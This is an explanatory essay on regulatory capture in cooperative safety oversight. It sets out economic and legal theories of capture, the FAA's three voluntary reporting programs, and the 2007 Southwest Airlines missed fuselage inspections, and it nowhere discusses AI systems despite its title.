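# Regulatory Capture in Collaborative Safety Oversight: Evidence from Other Industries and Safeguards for AI

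## What regulatory capture is and how voluntary safety reporting works

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Scholars developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century to explain why agencies created to restrain an industry sometimes ended up serving it. Commentators now invoke it after most large disasters, including the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010.

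Safety regulators are especially open to the charge of capture because many of them work closely with the firms they oversee. In a voluntary safety-reporting partnership, firms or their staff report hazards and violations to a regulator, which in exchange keeps the reports confidential, reduces the penalties, or both. American aviation has run such partnerships for half a century. A critic who sees a regulator forgive an airline's violations and then help correct them concludes that the airline has captured the regulator. A defender replies that the regulator would never have heard of the violations without the forgiveness. Resolving this disagreement requires a definition of capture that could apply to some cooperative programs but not to all of them.

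### Two complaints under one name

According to Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), capture occurs when regulation, in law or in application, consistently or repeatedly serves the industry's interest over the public's "by the intent and action of the industry itself." This definition excludes single bad decisions and policies that happen to suit an industry through luck, error or bureaucratic drift. The words "in application" matter for safety because they extend the definition beyond statutes to inspectors' daily decisions.

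Capture also comes in degrees. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with the policy and the agency replaced entirely. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains on balance. The distinction depends on the effect on the public, not the regulator's motives, so an inspector who acts only to please an airline could still be a case of weak capture if his inspections leave passengers safer than no inspections would. Carpenter and Moss expect weak capture to be fairly common. In the conclusion to the same volume, they suspect that strong capture is much rarer, but they base this judgment on case studies, mostly of American agencies, rather than a count.

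Regulatory capture can refer to two different complaints. The older one is that regulation shuts out rivals. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, using truck weight limits and occupational licences as examples. Such rules benefit established firms by keeping newcomers out, at customers' expense. The newer complaint, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, is that organized firms make a rule or its enforcement weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. Safety oversight mostly raises the second complaint, and the two call for different remedies. Repeal may be the remedy for a rule that exists to keep competitors out. If firms have weakened a safety rule, repeal would free them from what remains of it, and if the rule is beyond repair, a new framework that binds them properly may be better.

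Firms can reach either result in several ways. They can hold out the prospect of a job, which is why people worry about the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees. They can threaten lawsuits or political trouble. Information capture arises because the regulator depends on the industry for facts and expertise. In cultural capture, a term Carpenter and Moss take from their contributor James Kwak, regulators come to share the industry's outlook without bribes or promises, and perhaps without noticing. Cooperative programs are most exposed to these last two because they rely on information from the firm and put its staff in regular contact with the regulator's.

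In a law review article, Reiss (2014) argues that calling a close relationship between regulator and industry "capture" condemns it in advance and obscures its benefits, such as what the regulator learns from industry. This objection is especially strong in safety work, where the firm often has facts that nobody else has.

### What inspectors cannot see

In a hypothetical case, a federal safety order requires airlines to measure the hinge bolts on a cargo door for wear, but one airline's printed task card leaves out the measurement. A mechanic follows the card and signs for the work on four aircraft. By the time she reads the original order and notices the omission, the aircraft are carrying passengers. An inspector who looked them over would find doors that closed and fully signed paperwork.

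The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, traditionally relied on spot checks. It had about 4,000 inspectors when Mills (2010) studied its reporting programs in *The Promise of Collaborative Voluntary Partnerships*. As a measure of what spot checks miss, Mills notes that for about 90 percent of the reports employees filed under one program, neither the FAA nor the airline had any other evidence of the event.

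A crash had already shown the danger of keeping safety information inside one company. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

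Firms have a reason to keep quiet about safety problems, because reporting them can bring penalties. Mills recounts that in the late 1980s Continental Airlines hired former FAA inspectors to audit its operations, told its local FAA office what they had found, and was fined for it. He calls the resulting standoff a "regulation dilemma." Both sides save money when the regulator cooperates and the firm polices itself. But the regulator has reason to return to strict enforcement, because it fears that firms will exploit leniency or that outsiders will see it as capture. The firm has reason to conceal problems, because it fears being penalised for disclosing them.

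The FAA dealt with this problem by giving up some of its power to punish in exchange for information. It has done so through three main programs with rather different terms.

### One lapse through three programs

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program | Aviation Safety Action Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1976 | 1990 | 1997 |
| Who reports | Any individual in aviation | The airline | The airline's employees |
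| Who reads the report | Analysts at NASA | The FAA inspector responsible for that part of the airline | A committee of airline, union and FAA |
| Who checks the fix | Nobody within the program | The airline, then the inspector and the office manager | The committee, which cannot compel the airline |
| Reports in 2009 | 48,000 | 1,200 | 45,000 |

**The Aviation Safety Reporting System** grew out of the TWA crash. The FAA pays for it but asked NASA, the US space agency, to receive the reports, because few people would confess to the regulator that could suspend their certificates. The mechanic fills in a form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may telephone her for details. NASA removes everything that could identify her and destroys the original. As proof that she reported, it sends back the strip from the top of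 the form, which carries her name and a date stamp, and keeps no copy of it.

She will need proof of her report if the FAA later discovers the missed measurement another way. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that she committed a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if she meets its conditions. The lapse must have been inadvertent, the FAA must have found no violation by her in the previous five years, and she must prove that she reported within ten days of the lapse or of when she became aware of it or should have. The waiver of penalties does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that reveals a lack of competence. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the federal accident investigators and the FAA, without removing the names.

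Nobody in this program checks that the airline corrects its task card. NASA can alert an organization that has the power to act, but it relies on that organization's goodwill. After a 2023 notice about confusing pavement markings at Los Angeles airport, for example, the airport committed to repainting and enlarging them. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. Mechanics filed only 260 of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026.

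NASA removes the names of both the mechanic and the airline, so, as Mills observes, the reports did little to help the FAA target inspections at particular airlines. If the door were badly designed, an alert could warn every airline that flies it, but a misprint on one airline's card is much harder to address this way. Anonymity also leaves an airline little to capture, since the airline has no say in the process and the FAA gives up only a penalty against one person.

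**The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program** handles self-disclosure, meaning a firm's own report to the regulator that it has broken a rule. Suppose that the mechanic also tells her supervisor on Monday. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) lays down five conditions that the airline must now meet:

1. It notifies the FAA immediately, and no later than 24 hours after detecting the violation, before the FAA has learned of it by other means.
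2. The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
3. The violation raises no reasonable question about the airline's qualification to operate.
4. The airline took immediate action to end the violation. Here that would mean keeping the four aircraft on the ground until somebody measured the bolts.
5. It has, or is preparing, a "comprehensive fix" to stop the lapse from recurring, with a schedule and a self-audit at the end.

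An airline ordinarily gets no protection if it reports a problem only because an inspection is under way or scheduled, or if it reports one in connection with an accident.

The disclosure goes to the airline's principal inspector, the FAA official who oversees the relevant part of its operations. The inspector accepts it, returns it for more detail or rejects it, and the manager of the inspector's office reviews every acceptance. The airline must submit a written report within ten business days that identifies root causes and proposes a fix, though it may take up to thirty calendar days to complete it. The inspector can send the report back as often as necessary. The FAA monitors the work while the airline carries out the fix. The airline then audits the result, and the inspector and the office manager sign off. In the invented case, the fix would presumably include a corrected card, a search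 for other cards with the same fault, and a check some months later that mechanics were measuring bolts.

In return, the FAA takes no action against the airline. In 2010, according to Mills, a successful disclosure still ended in a letter of correction, but the FAA dropped that requirement in October 2015. But the FAA has become stricter toward failed disclosures. Mills found that it could pursue an airline over a rejected disclosure only if it had independent evidence of the violation. Under the 2024 rules, it may use the entire contents of a rejected report, unless it rejected the report because no violation had occurred. Following a 2012 statute, the FAA also checks for repeat violations. It confirms that neither an inspector nor the airline has already found a violation with the same root causes, then decides case by case whether to extend protection. AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection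 of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023) covered an FAA notice that also warned that such reviews could lead to enforcement.

Of the three programs, this one gives a firm the most to gain from a friendly regulator. One inspector judges whether the lapse was inadvertent, whether the airline acted fast enough and whether the fix works, and the only routine second opinion comes from the manager of the same office. Either the inspector or the airline can take a disagreement about the fix to a higher level of the FAA, but this safeguard doesn't help when they agree too readily. That weakness surfaced at Southwest Airlines in 2007. Outsiders have difficulty noticing such cases because federal rules keep the disclosures from the public.

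**The Aviation Safety Action Program** adds a third party. The mechanic reports through a program that the airline, her union and the FAA run together under a signed agreement. A committee with one representative from each reviews her report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) requires the three to decide by consensus, which means each can accept the result even if they don't think it is the best one. If they cannot agree on a report that involves an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides. That member may skip meetings on minor matters but must attend when the committee reviews a report of regulatory noncompliance, such as hers.

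Once the committee accepts the mechanic's report, the FAA takes no action against her, and the airline may not use the report to discipline her. Because nobody else knew of the lapse, hers is a "sole-source" report, and the committee cannot reject it for being late. The program excludes reckless or intentional violations and events outside her job, and the committee may also exclude a repeat of a lapse it has already dealt with. The program also excludes anything that appears to involve crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or deliberate falsification, which the FAA calls the "Big Five." If her report fell into one of these five categories, the FAA could use all of it as evidence and the airline could discipline her. After most other exclusions, the FAA's committee member gives the agency only the basic facts of the event, and the agency has to investigate for itself.

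The committee has power over the mechanic but very little over the airline. It can require her to retrain, and she loses her protection if she does not complete the training to its satisfaction. It can only recommend changes to the task card, which the airline may adopt, modify or decline. The program's manager, usually a company employee, records the reason for any refusal. Once a year the committee reviews whether past corrections have worked. Mills, who sat in on three committee meetings, reports that some committees waited for a more conspicuous event before taking a systemic problem to senior management.

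A self-disclosure by the airline can close this gap. The FAA may accept one even if it already knows of the violation from the mechanic's report, and according to Mills, 9.8 percent of disclosures began with an employee's report. The airline is then protected only if it makes the fix. However, the FAA may treat the committee's remedy for the employee as all or part of the airline's comprehensive fix if it determines that the employee was entirely responsible for the violation and no deficiency in the company's procedures contributed. In the invented case the card was wrong, so a refresher course for one mechanic should not be enough. An airline would prefer a finding that the mechanic alone was at fault, and the FAA's staff have to resist it.

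### Why a low penalty count proves little

If the FAA did not fine this airline all year, that alone would not show why. The airline may have broken few rules. It may have broken many but promptly disclosed the violations and fixed their causes, as the program is meant to encourage. Or its inspector may have accepted whatever it sent in.

Counting disclosures instead does not help much. FAA staff told Mills that an airline with thorough internal audits and a trusting relationship with its FAA office will typically disclose more than an airline with weak audits, so it can look less safe to anyone who sees only the totals. The totals also don't show how serious each violation was. It would be more useful to know whether the four aircraft stayed on the ground and whether the same root cause recurred the following year, but that information is in the confidential files.

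Carpenter and Moss propose a test with three parts. Anyone who alleges capture should:

- state what the public interest is, in terms that somebody could dispute and show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted, and meant to act, to bring about that shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

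For the invented airline, the public interest might be that no aircraft flies with a safety check overdue and that disclosed lapses do not recur. If an inspector accepted late disclosures month after month and signed off fixes that nobody had tested, that would show a shift away from that interest. The third part would need evidence that the airline had sought this leniency. An office with too few staff to read the files could produce the same record, meeting the second part of the test but not the third.

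Famous evidence of capture often falls short of this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new railroad commission, because as it aged it would adopt "the business and railroad view of things." Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. They argue that an industry's motive is not enough to prove capture, and that benefit is not enough either, since almost any regulation leaves somebody better off. In their view, the American case that comes closest to meeting the standard is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled entry to the airline business, but even there they find industry action hard to prove.

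The third requirement is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it may cause them to miss real cases. They accept that risk because they think false alarms are far more common. The requirement is hardest to meet in cases of cultural capture. An inspector who has gradually adopted the airline's view may enforce the rules as weakly as one who wants a job there, but under this definition he counts as captured only if the airline deliberately set out to shape his outlook. The distinction matters little to passengers, since the bolts go unmeasured either way, but it does affect the remedy. More staff would help an office that cannot keep up with its files, but would do much less for one that an airline has learned to influence.

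## Theories of how cooperation weakens or strengthens enforcement

### Regulation for sale

Whether an airline can influence its inspectors depends partly on what each side stands to gain. Stigler's 1971 article made this kind of analysis standard among economists. He treated regulation as a product that politicians supply to industries in exchange for campaign money, jobs for party members and help at elections. According to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, an industry can seek four benefits from this exchange: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices.

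Industries can outbid the public because they have few members and are easy to organize, a point Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose a weaker maintenance rule would save ten airlines $50 million a year in total and impose extra risk worth 70 cents on each of 100 million passengers. The change would do $70 million of harm to save $50 million. But each airline has $5 million at stake and will pay a lobbyist to support the change, while no passenger will take the time to oppose it over 70 cents.

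Stigler's own evidence was thin. He found that states set stricter truck weight limits where railroad hauls were short and trucks competed most with trains, and he inferred that the railroads had obtained the limits. Carrigan and Coglianese suggest that states with long hauls may instead have had looser limits because they had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. Later events also fit the theory poorly. By the early 1980s the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted environmental rules that industry opposed. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that powerful firms shape regulation to serve their own interests, but rejects the conclusion that regulation always does more harm than the problem it addresses.

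### The price of an honest inspector

Stigler made little distinction between legislators and the officials who apply their laws. In safety work, capture often starts with the officials, between a firm and the inspector who visits it. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, published in a journal in 1991) models that relationship with three parties: a firm, an agency that oversees it, and Congress, which sets the terms for both but relies on the agency for facts. The firm knows its production costs and Congress does not, so a low-cost firm can pass itself off as a high-cost one and keep the difference. The agency sometimes discovers the firm's real costs. It cannot forge evidence, but it can pretend to have found nothing, and the firm will pay it to do so.

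Their firm is a monopoly hiding its costs, but the same arithmetic applies to an airline hiding a defect. Suppose that hiding the defect is worth $5 million to the airline, and that each dollar it spends on favors is worth 40 cents to the inspector. The airline would spend at most $5 million on favors, which would be worth $2 million to him. He will therefore report the defect only if his reward for honesty is worth at least $2 million to him. In general, the reward must be at least the firm's stake divided by (1 + λ), where λ is the extra cost to the firm of giving the inspector a dollar's worth of favors. Here λ is 1.5, because the airline spends $2.50 for every dollar of benefit to the inspector.

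Laffont and Tirole note that cash bribes are rare. More common favors are the hope of a later job with the firm or its lawyers, personal friendship, and a quiet life for the agency, because a contented firm does not criticize it in public. Favors are worth less to officials than firms spend on them, because bribery carries a risk of prosecution, officials would rather have cash than a dinner of the same price, and many dislike betraying the public. A job offer may lose less of its value than a bribe. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that a firm may prefer job offers because hiring is public, so serving inspectors can see that the firm rewards leniency.

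An ordinary agency threatens to dismiss an inspector who is caught concealing a defect, rather than paying him $2 million to report it. But if auditors discover only one concealment in ten, deterring an inspector who cares only about money would take a threatened loss of $20 million, which is more than his career is worth. The agency will therefore want to reduce the other two numbers. A cooling-off period that cut the value of favors from 40 cents to 10 would lower the required reward to $500,000.

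In Laffont and Tirole's main result, a Congress that fears capture reduces what the firm can gain from the agency's silence. It moves the firm closer to a contract that reimburses its costs, which leaves less profit to hide but also gives the firm less reason to be efficient. Nobody takes a bribe in the solution to the basic model, and the harm is the contract's weaker incentive for efficiency. Laffont and Tirole therefore call actual collusion only the "tip of the iceberg." The equivalent in safety regulation might be requiring every airline to follow a fixed inspection schedule, even when a trusted inspector could have approved a better one.

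In this model, cooperation can make capture more or less likely. If $1 million of the airline's $5 million stake is the fine and the other $4 million is the cost of grounding and repairing aircraft, a cooperative regulator that waives the fine lowers the stake to $4 million. Honesty then has to be worth only $1.6 million to the inspector. But cooperation also brings him into regular contact with the airline's managers, which may make favors easier to deliver. The two effects cancel out if each dollar the airline spends on favors is now worth 50 cents to him. At 60 cents, honesty has to be worth $2.4 million, compared with $2 million before the waiver.

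Several assumptions limit the result. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants what is best for society, that the firm learns what the agency has found, and that the firm and the agency can trust each other to keep a secret bargain. They also fix the chance that the agency discovers the truth, treating it as a matter of budget, so their model covers inspectors who suppress findings but not inspectors who fail to look for them.

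### Why a firm would report itself

A firm that reports a defect before the inspector finds it does not have to offer the inspector anything. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out when a firm will report its own violation. A firm that breaks a rule and stays silent may be caught and fined. If the chance of detection is 10 percent and the fine is $1 million, silence costs the firm $100,000 on average, so it will report itself only if the fine for reporting is $100,000 or less.

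A reporting fine of exactly $100,000 leaves deterrence unchanged, since a firm still gains from a violation only if the violation is worth more than $100,000 to it. But the regulator saves money because it no longer needs to inspect firms that have reported themselves. If 300 of 1,000 firms break the rule and report it, a 10 percent inspection rate requires 70 inspections instead of 100. A firm that dislikes risk also benefits, because it trades a small chance of a very large fine for a certain but much smaller one.

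The arrangement works only if firms that stay silent still expect inspections. If cooperation cuts the chance of detection to 2 percent, perhaps because inspectors are busy processing reports, the expected fine for staying silent falls to $20,000. Firms will then stop reporting if the fine for a reported violation remains $100,000. The regulator can bring reports back by lowering that fine to $20,000, but this weakens deterrence. Suppose an airline can save $60,000 by skipping an inspection of its own aircraft. When the chance of detection is 10 percent, it does the inspection because skipping it would cost $100,000. At 2 percent, it comes out $40,000 ahead by skipping the inspection, reporting the lapse and paying the $20,000 fine, so the number of reports may rise even as deterrence weakens.

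By this reasoning, the FAA's disclosure program looks dangerously generous, because in the basic model, letting airlines confess without a fine removes deterrence altogether. The program's other conditions have to deter violations instead. The program excludes intentional violations, so an airline that skipped the work on purpose should not qualify, and it requires a comprehensive fix, which costs money. If the fix and the audit after it cost an airline $100,000 more than ordinary compliance would have, they deter as well as a $100,000 fine, but they deter almost nothing if the inspector accepts a memo to staff as the fix.

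Firms can also report a minor violation to hide a serious one. Mills describes this as the likely result when a regulator cooperates and firms do not. In a version of their model with many kinds of violation, Kaplow and Shavell address this by having the regulator keep inspecting firms that report minor violations and inspect firms that report nothing at the highest rate. For example, if the fine for reporting is $100,000 for the gravest violation and $40,000 for a minor one, and the maximum total penalty is $1 million, the regulator should inspect 10 percent of firms that report nothing and 6.25 percent of those that report the minor violation. A firm that reports the minor violation to conceal the gravest one then pays $40,000 and faces a 6.25 percent chance of losing another $960,000. Its expected total is $100,000, the same as the fine for reporting the gravest violation, so it gains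 nothing by concealing it.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that firms know when they have broken a rule, know the odds of an inspection, and care only about money. Real firms sometimes don't report because they have misjudged the odds or never noticed the violation. In their basic model, Kaplow and Shavell also assume that handling a report costs nothing, though they later drop this assumption. If an inspection costs $50,000 and the regulator inspects one firm in ten, self-reporting saves the regulator money only when a report costs less than about $5,600 to handle. With one inspection in fifty, the limit is about $1,000. The FAA's process, with its written report, review by two officials and follow-up audit, may well cost more than that. But it also gets the aircraft repaired, a benefit the formula omits.

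### The regulation dilemma as a game

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the regulator announces its terms and keeps to them. The FAA did not do this with Continental Airlines, which paid a fine for what it had told its local FAA office. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz 1984) treats enforcement as a game in which neither side can rely on the other. The regulation dilemma that Mills describes draws on later work by Scholz and by the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash. This table illustrates the structure of the dilemma with invented payoffs, where a higher number is better for the party that receives it.

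| | Firm polices itself and reports | Firm evades |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator cooperates** | Regulator 4, firm 4 | Regulator 0, firm 6 |
| **Regulator enforces strictly** | Regulator 6, firm 0 | Regulator 3, firm 3 |

The firm does better by evading whether the regulator cooperates (a payoff of 6 rather than 4) or enforces strictly (3 rather than 0). The regulator likewise does better by enforcing strictly whatever the firm does, because strict enforcement wins easy penalties from an honest firm and protects the regulator from a dishonest one. Both sides therefore end up with 3, when they could have had 4 if the regulator had cooperated and the firm had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

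Cooperation can last when the regulator and the firm deal with each other repeatedly. The regulator can play tit for tat, cooperating until the firm cheats, punishing it in the next round, and forgiving it as soon as it behaves. Scholz describes such a strategy as both "vengeful and forgiving." It works only if the firm cares enough about later rounds and the available sanctions make evasion unattractive. With the payoffs above, cooperation lasts if each side values the next round at more than two-thirds of the present one. That value depends partly on how likely a next round is. An airline that counts next year's dollar as 95 cents and sees an 80 percent chance of facing the same inspector values the next round at 0.76 of the present one, which is enough. If a rotation rule lowers the chance to 60 percent, the figure falls to 0.57 and the airline does better to cheat now. Rotation would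 weaken cooperation less if the next inspector read the airline's file and treated it according to its record.

Vengeance also requires a penalty that the regulator can use. An agency whose only penalty is grounding the whole airline will not impose it over a missing signature, and the airline knows that. In *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the economist and lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite recommend an "enforcement pyramid," with persuasion at the base and progressively harsher penalties above it, so that the regulator has a response suited to each degree of defiance. They draw on a study of 96 Australian regulators, which identified a group that had enormous powers, such as closing a business or halting production on an oil rig, but almost never used them. Persuasion may have been enough for these agencies because firms feared their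 powers, but the study could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals, so it cannot rule out that some had become too lenient.

### Adding a third party

Repeated meetings let a firm and an inspector learn to trust each other, but they also give the firm time to win the inspector over. This is the central problem in *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991). The usual remedies for capture are to limit inspectors' discretion, rotate them between firms, or have one agency oversee many industries, but each also makes cooperation harder to establish.

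Ayres and Braithwaite regard some capture as beneficial. They model capture as the weight an official gives to the firm's payoff alongside his agency's. With the payoffs in the table, a weight below one-third leaves his choices unchanged. Between one-third and one-half, he no longer wants to punish a firm that polices itself, but he still punishes one that evades. This partial capture leaves both the agency and the firm better off. Above one-half, he lets the firm evade, and nothing in the relationship keeps the weight from rising that far. Ayres and Braithwaite also suspect that many agencies are not tempted to punish cooperative firms, and where they are right, partial capture brings no benefit.

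Their remedy is tripartism, which gives a union or public-interest group the regulator's information, a place in negotiations, and the power to prosecute if the regulator will not. A firm that wants leniency it does not deserve must then win over both the regulator and the group, which represents people who would bear the risk. The group does not need to attend every meeting. In the early 1980s, an Australian consumer federation could staff only about 50 of the national standards body's committees at a time, so it asked to see drafts and minutes from some of the others. The standards body had good reason to warn the federation about anything that affected consumers, because the federation would probably find out later and make trouble.

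Choosing the third party is difficult because it may share the regulated firm's interest in hiding information. In one version of Laffont and Tirole's model, environmentalists want a polluting monopoly to produce less, which it does when Congress does not know its true costs. The monopoly also gains from Congress's ignorance, so the two groups, normally opponents, both want the costs hidden. Better-organized environmentalists then raise the monopoly's profit, provided that Congress cannot shut it down. In another version, environmentalists want the firm to install pollution controls, and hiding information would only hurt them.

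For safety programs, then, the third party should be one that benefits when the truth comes out. A passengers' group plausibly qualifies. A mechanics' union, which holds the third seat in the FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program, may benefit only in some cases. It would want the committee to blame the airline's faulty task card instead of its member. But if a lapse would embarrass both the mechanic and the airline, the union and the airline might both prefer to call it minor.

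The companion paper *The Politics of Government Decision Making: Regulatory Institutions* (1988), also by Laffont and Tirole, gives advocacy groups a more useful role as watchdogs that can challenge a biased regulator at a public hearing. How much this helps depends on how well they monitor, and a volunteer group may lack the expertise of an airline's engineers. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a reply to Ayres and Braithwaite, argues that they underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence and doubts that their proposals would serve the general welfare. Someone also has to choose the group, and a firm would prefer one unlikely to challenge it. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss letting voters decide, either through party platforms or through vouchers that citizens assign to groups they trust. They call their case purely theoretical and ask others to find out where it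 holds.

### Capture without a bargain

All of these models describe officials who knowingly fail the public, but under information capture or cultural capture, an inspector can do so in good faith.

In a 2010 article on information capture, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how firms can gain control of rulemaking by overwhelming an agency with technical material. Officials must read and answer it, but public-interest groups lack the resources to do so, and the rule comes to favor those who can. An inspector may face the opposite problem of having too little material, all of it from the firm. For example, an aviation inspector may receive an airline's root-cause analysis but have no test results of his own to check it against. Rewarding him for honesty would not help, because he isn't hiding anything.

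In his chapter on financial regulation, James Kwak argues that cultural capture works through regulators' judgment, because they more readily adopt the views of people they identify with, people whose status they admire, and people they know socially. These influences matter most when the technical question is hard and the evidence is ambiguous, because an official then relies on whoever seems trustworthy. An inspector who trained as an airline mechanic and has worked with the same maintenance director for eight years may see a late disclosure as an honest mistake. The bias is hard for him to notice because he may be right.

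An extension of Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which inspectors can miss violations, shows how much such failures could weaken deterrence, although they had ordinary mistakes in mind. Suppose that the regulator still inspects one violator in ten and the fine is still $1 million, but the inspector now recognizes only one violation in five. The expected cost of silence is 10 percent × 20 percent × $1 million, or $20,000. Deterrence has fallen as far as it did when the chance of detection dropped to 2 percent, although the number of inspections is the same and nobody has taken a favor. A cooling-off period would do little to help this inspector recognize violations. He needs independent data, or a colleague who has not spent eight years with the same maintenance director.

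### The case for closeness

Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, argues that keeping a distance from industry also has drawbacks. Firms tell a friendly regulator things they would keep from a hostile one. When they comply willingly, they do so at lower cost and sometimes more fully. They can also warn the regulator that a rule will backfire. A close relationship should be judged against the realistic alternatives, and an underfunded regulator that fights its industry for every document may be worse. Reiss finds no clear line between capture and collaboration, which differ in degree or in how things turned out.

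In 2001, the FAA adopted a rule promising not to use voluntarily submitted safety information to punish anyone and not to release it to the public. The facts fit both a cynical reading, that the airlines got exactly what they wanted, and a more favorable one. Reiss points out that the promise removed one of the airlines' main reasons for staying silent, and that they used the reporting programs more afterwards.

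The earlier models support part of this argument, as long as favors do not become much easier to deliver and firms that stay silent still fear detection.

Reiss's evidence on outcomes is weaker. She cites the very low rate of fatal airline accidents and says that close relations "certainly did not harm" safety and may have helped, but concedes that she cannot attribute the decline in accidents to voluntary reporting. The accident rate has been falling since the 1960s, before the first of the programs began, and better engines, radar and training could have hidden some harm from lax oversight. Her article, which she calls a "thought piece", presents no new data, and she treats the choice between close and distant relations as an empirical question that scholars have studied too little.

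Reiss gives a useful warning about inferring capture from accidents. In April 2011, part of the skin of a Southwest Airlines jet tore open in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing. Southwest had been at the center of a scandal over lax FAA oversight four years earlier, so capture was an obvious possible explanation. Accident investigators found no sign that the airline had skipped required inspections. The FAA, the airline and the manufacturer had all believed that this part of the fuselage could not fail in that way, so nobody had checked it. Reiss interprets this as a shared mistake, which seems right on the evidence. But it is also the kind of mistake a regulator makes when it gets its engineering assumptions from the manufacturer, and one accident is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

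### What each theory predicts in enforcement data

Penalties should fall under almost all of these theories, so to distinguish between them, researchers have to look at where penalties fall and what else changes at the same time. The predictions below extend the theories to inspection records, which most of the theorists did not discuss.

| Theory | What the records should show | What would count against it |
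|---|---|---|
| Regulation for sale (Stigler) | Rules and penalties weigh more heavily on newcomers than on established firms | Costly rules that established firms fought and lost |
| The inspector's bargain (Laffont and Tirole) | Inspectors miss expensive violations more often than cheap ones, especially at firms that might hire them | The same leniency whatever the violation would cost the firm |
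| Self-reporting (Kaplow and Shavell) | Disclosures of serious violations rise with the inspection rate and with the fines for concealment | Serious disclosures continue after inspections stop |
| The regulation dilemma (Scholz) | Penalties are light after a disclosure and heavy after a concealment | Leniency regardless of the firm's record |
| Tripartism (Ayres and Braithwaite) | Enforcement holds up better in long relationships where an outside group sees the files | No difference between offices with and without such a group |
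| Information capture | Inspectors miss most in highly technical areas, and less once they have their own data | Independent data change nothing |
| Cultural capture | Inspectors find less the longer they stay with a firm, even if they never seek a job there | A new inspector finds no more than the last one did |
| Beneficial closeness (Reiss) | Accidents and repeat violations fall along with penalties | Penalties fall while repeat violations rise |

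Each of these tests has flaws. Firms that volunteer for a partnership may have been safer to begin with, in which case their good records are weak evidence that the program works. Aviation accidents are so rare that a regulator could deteriorate for years without a detectable rise in accidents.

Several explanations can fit the same number of recorded violations. Suppose an inspector records three violations a year at an airline for six years, and his successor finds twelve in her first year. He may have concealed nine a year in the hope of a job. He may have grown so used to the airline that he stopped noticing them. Or he may have had the airline fix them without writing them up, as some agencies expect cooperative inspectors to do. A researcher could check whether the missing violations were the expensive ones to fix, whether the airline later hired him, and whether the aircraft still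 had the same faults when his successor arrived. If the faults were still there, he had not been getting them fixed. If they were also mostly cheap to repair, and he retired instead of joining the airline, he more likely stopped noticing them than hid them in the hope of a job.

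## Investigations of US airline oversight

Enforcement records seldom show why an inspector was lenient. In the 2007 Southwest Airlines case, the inspector eventually told investigators his reason, and his colleagues, his manager and the airline gave their own accounts of the same weeks. The case led to a congressional hearing and to reforms, which federal auditors checked over the next twelve years.

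### The missed fuselage inspections

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later issued an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or repair a type of aircraft, for older 737s. It required airlines to check the fuselage for cracks every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000. An airline that finds it has missed a check must ground the aircraft immediately, and an FAA inspector who learns of the lapse must make sure it does.

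Southwest discovered on March 14, 2007, that it had missed these checks. The inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department, investigated the following year. According to the inspector general's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership Programs* (2008), 46 aircraft had flown in violation of the directive for up to nine months, carrying an estimated 6 million passengers.

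On March 15, Southwest told its principal maintenance inspector, the FAA supervisor who oversaw its maintenance, about the overdue inspections. He encouraged the airline to file a formal self-disclosure, which would spare it any penalty, but did not order it to ground the aircraft. The FAA accepted the disclosure on March 19. Southwest stated that it was in compliance, meaning it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft, but some were still flying. In the eight days after Southwest first notified the FAA, the overdue aircraft made 1,451 flights with about 145,000 passengers. When mechanics inspected the aircraft, they found cracks in five.

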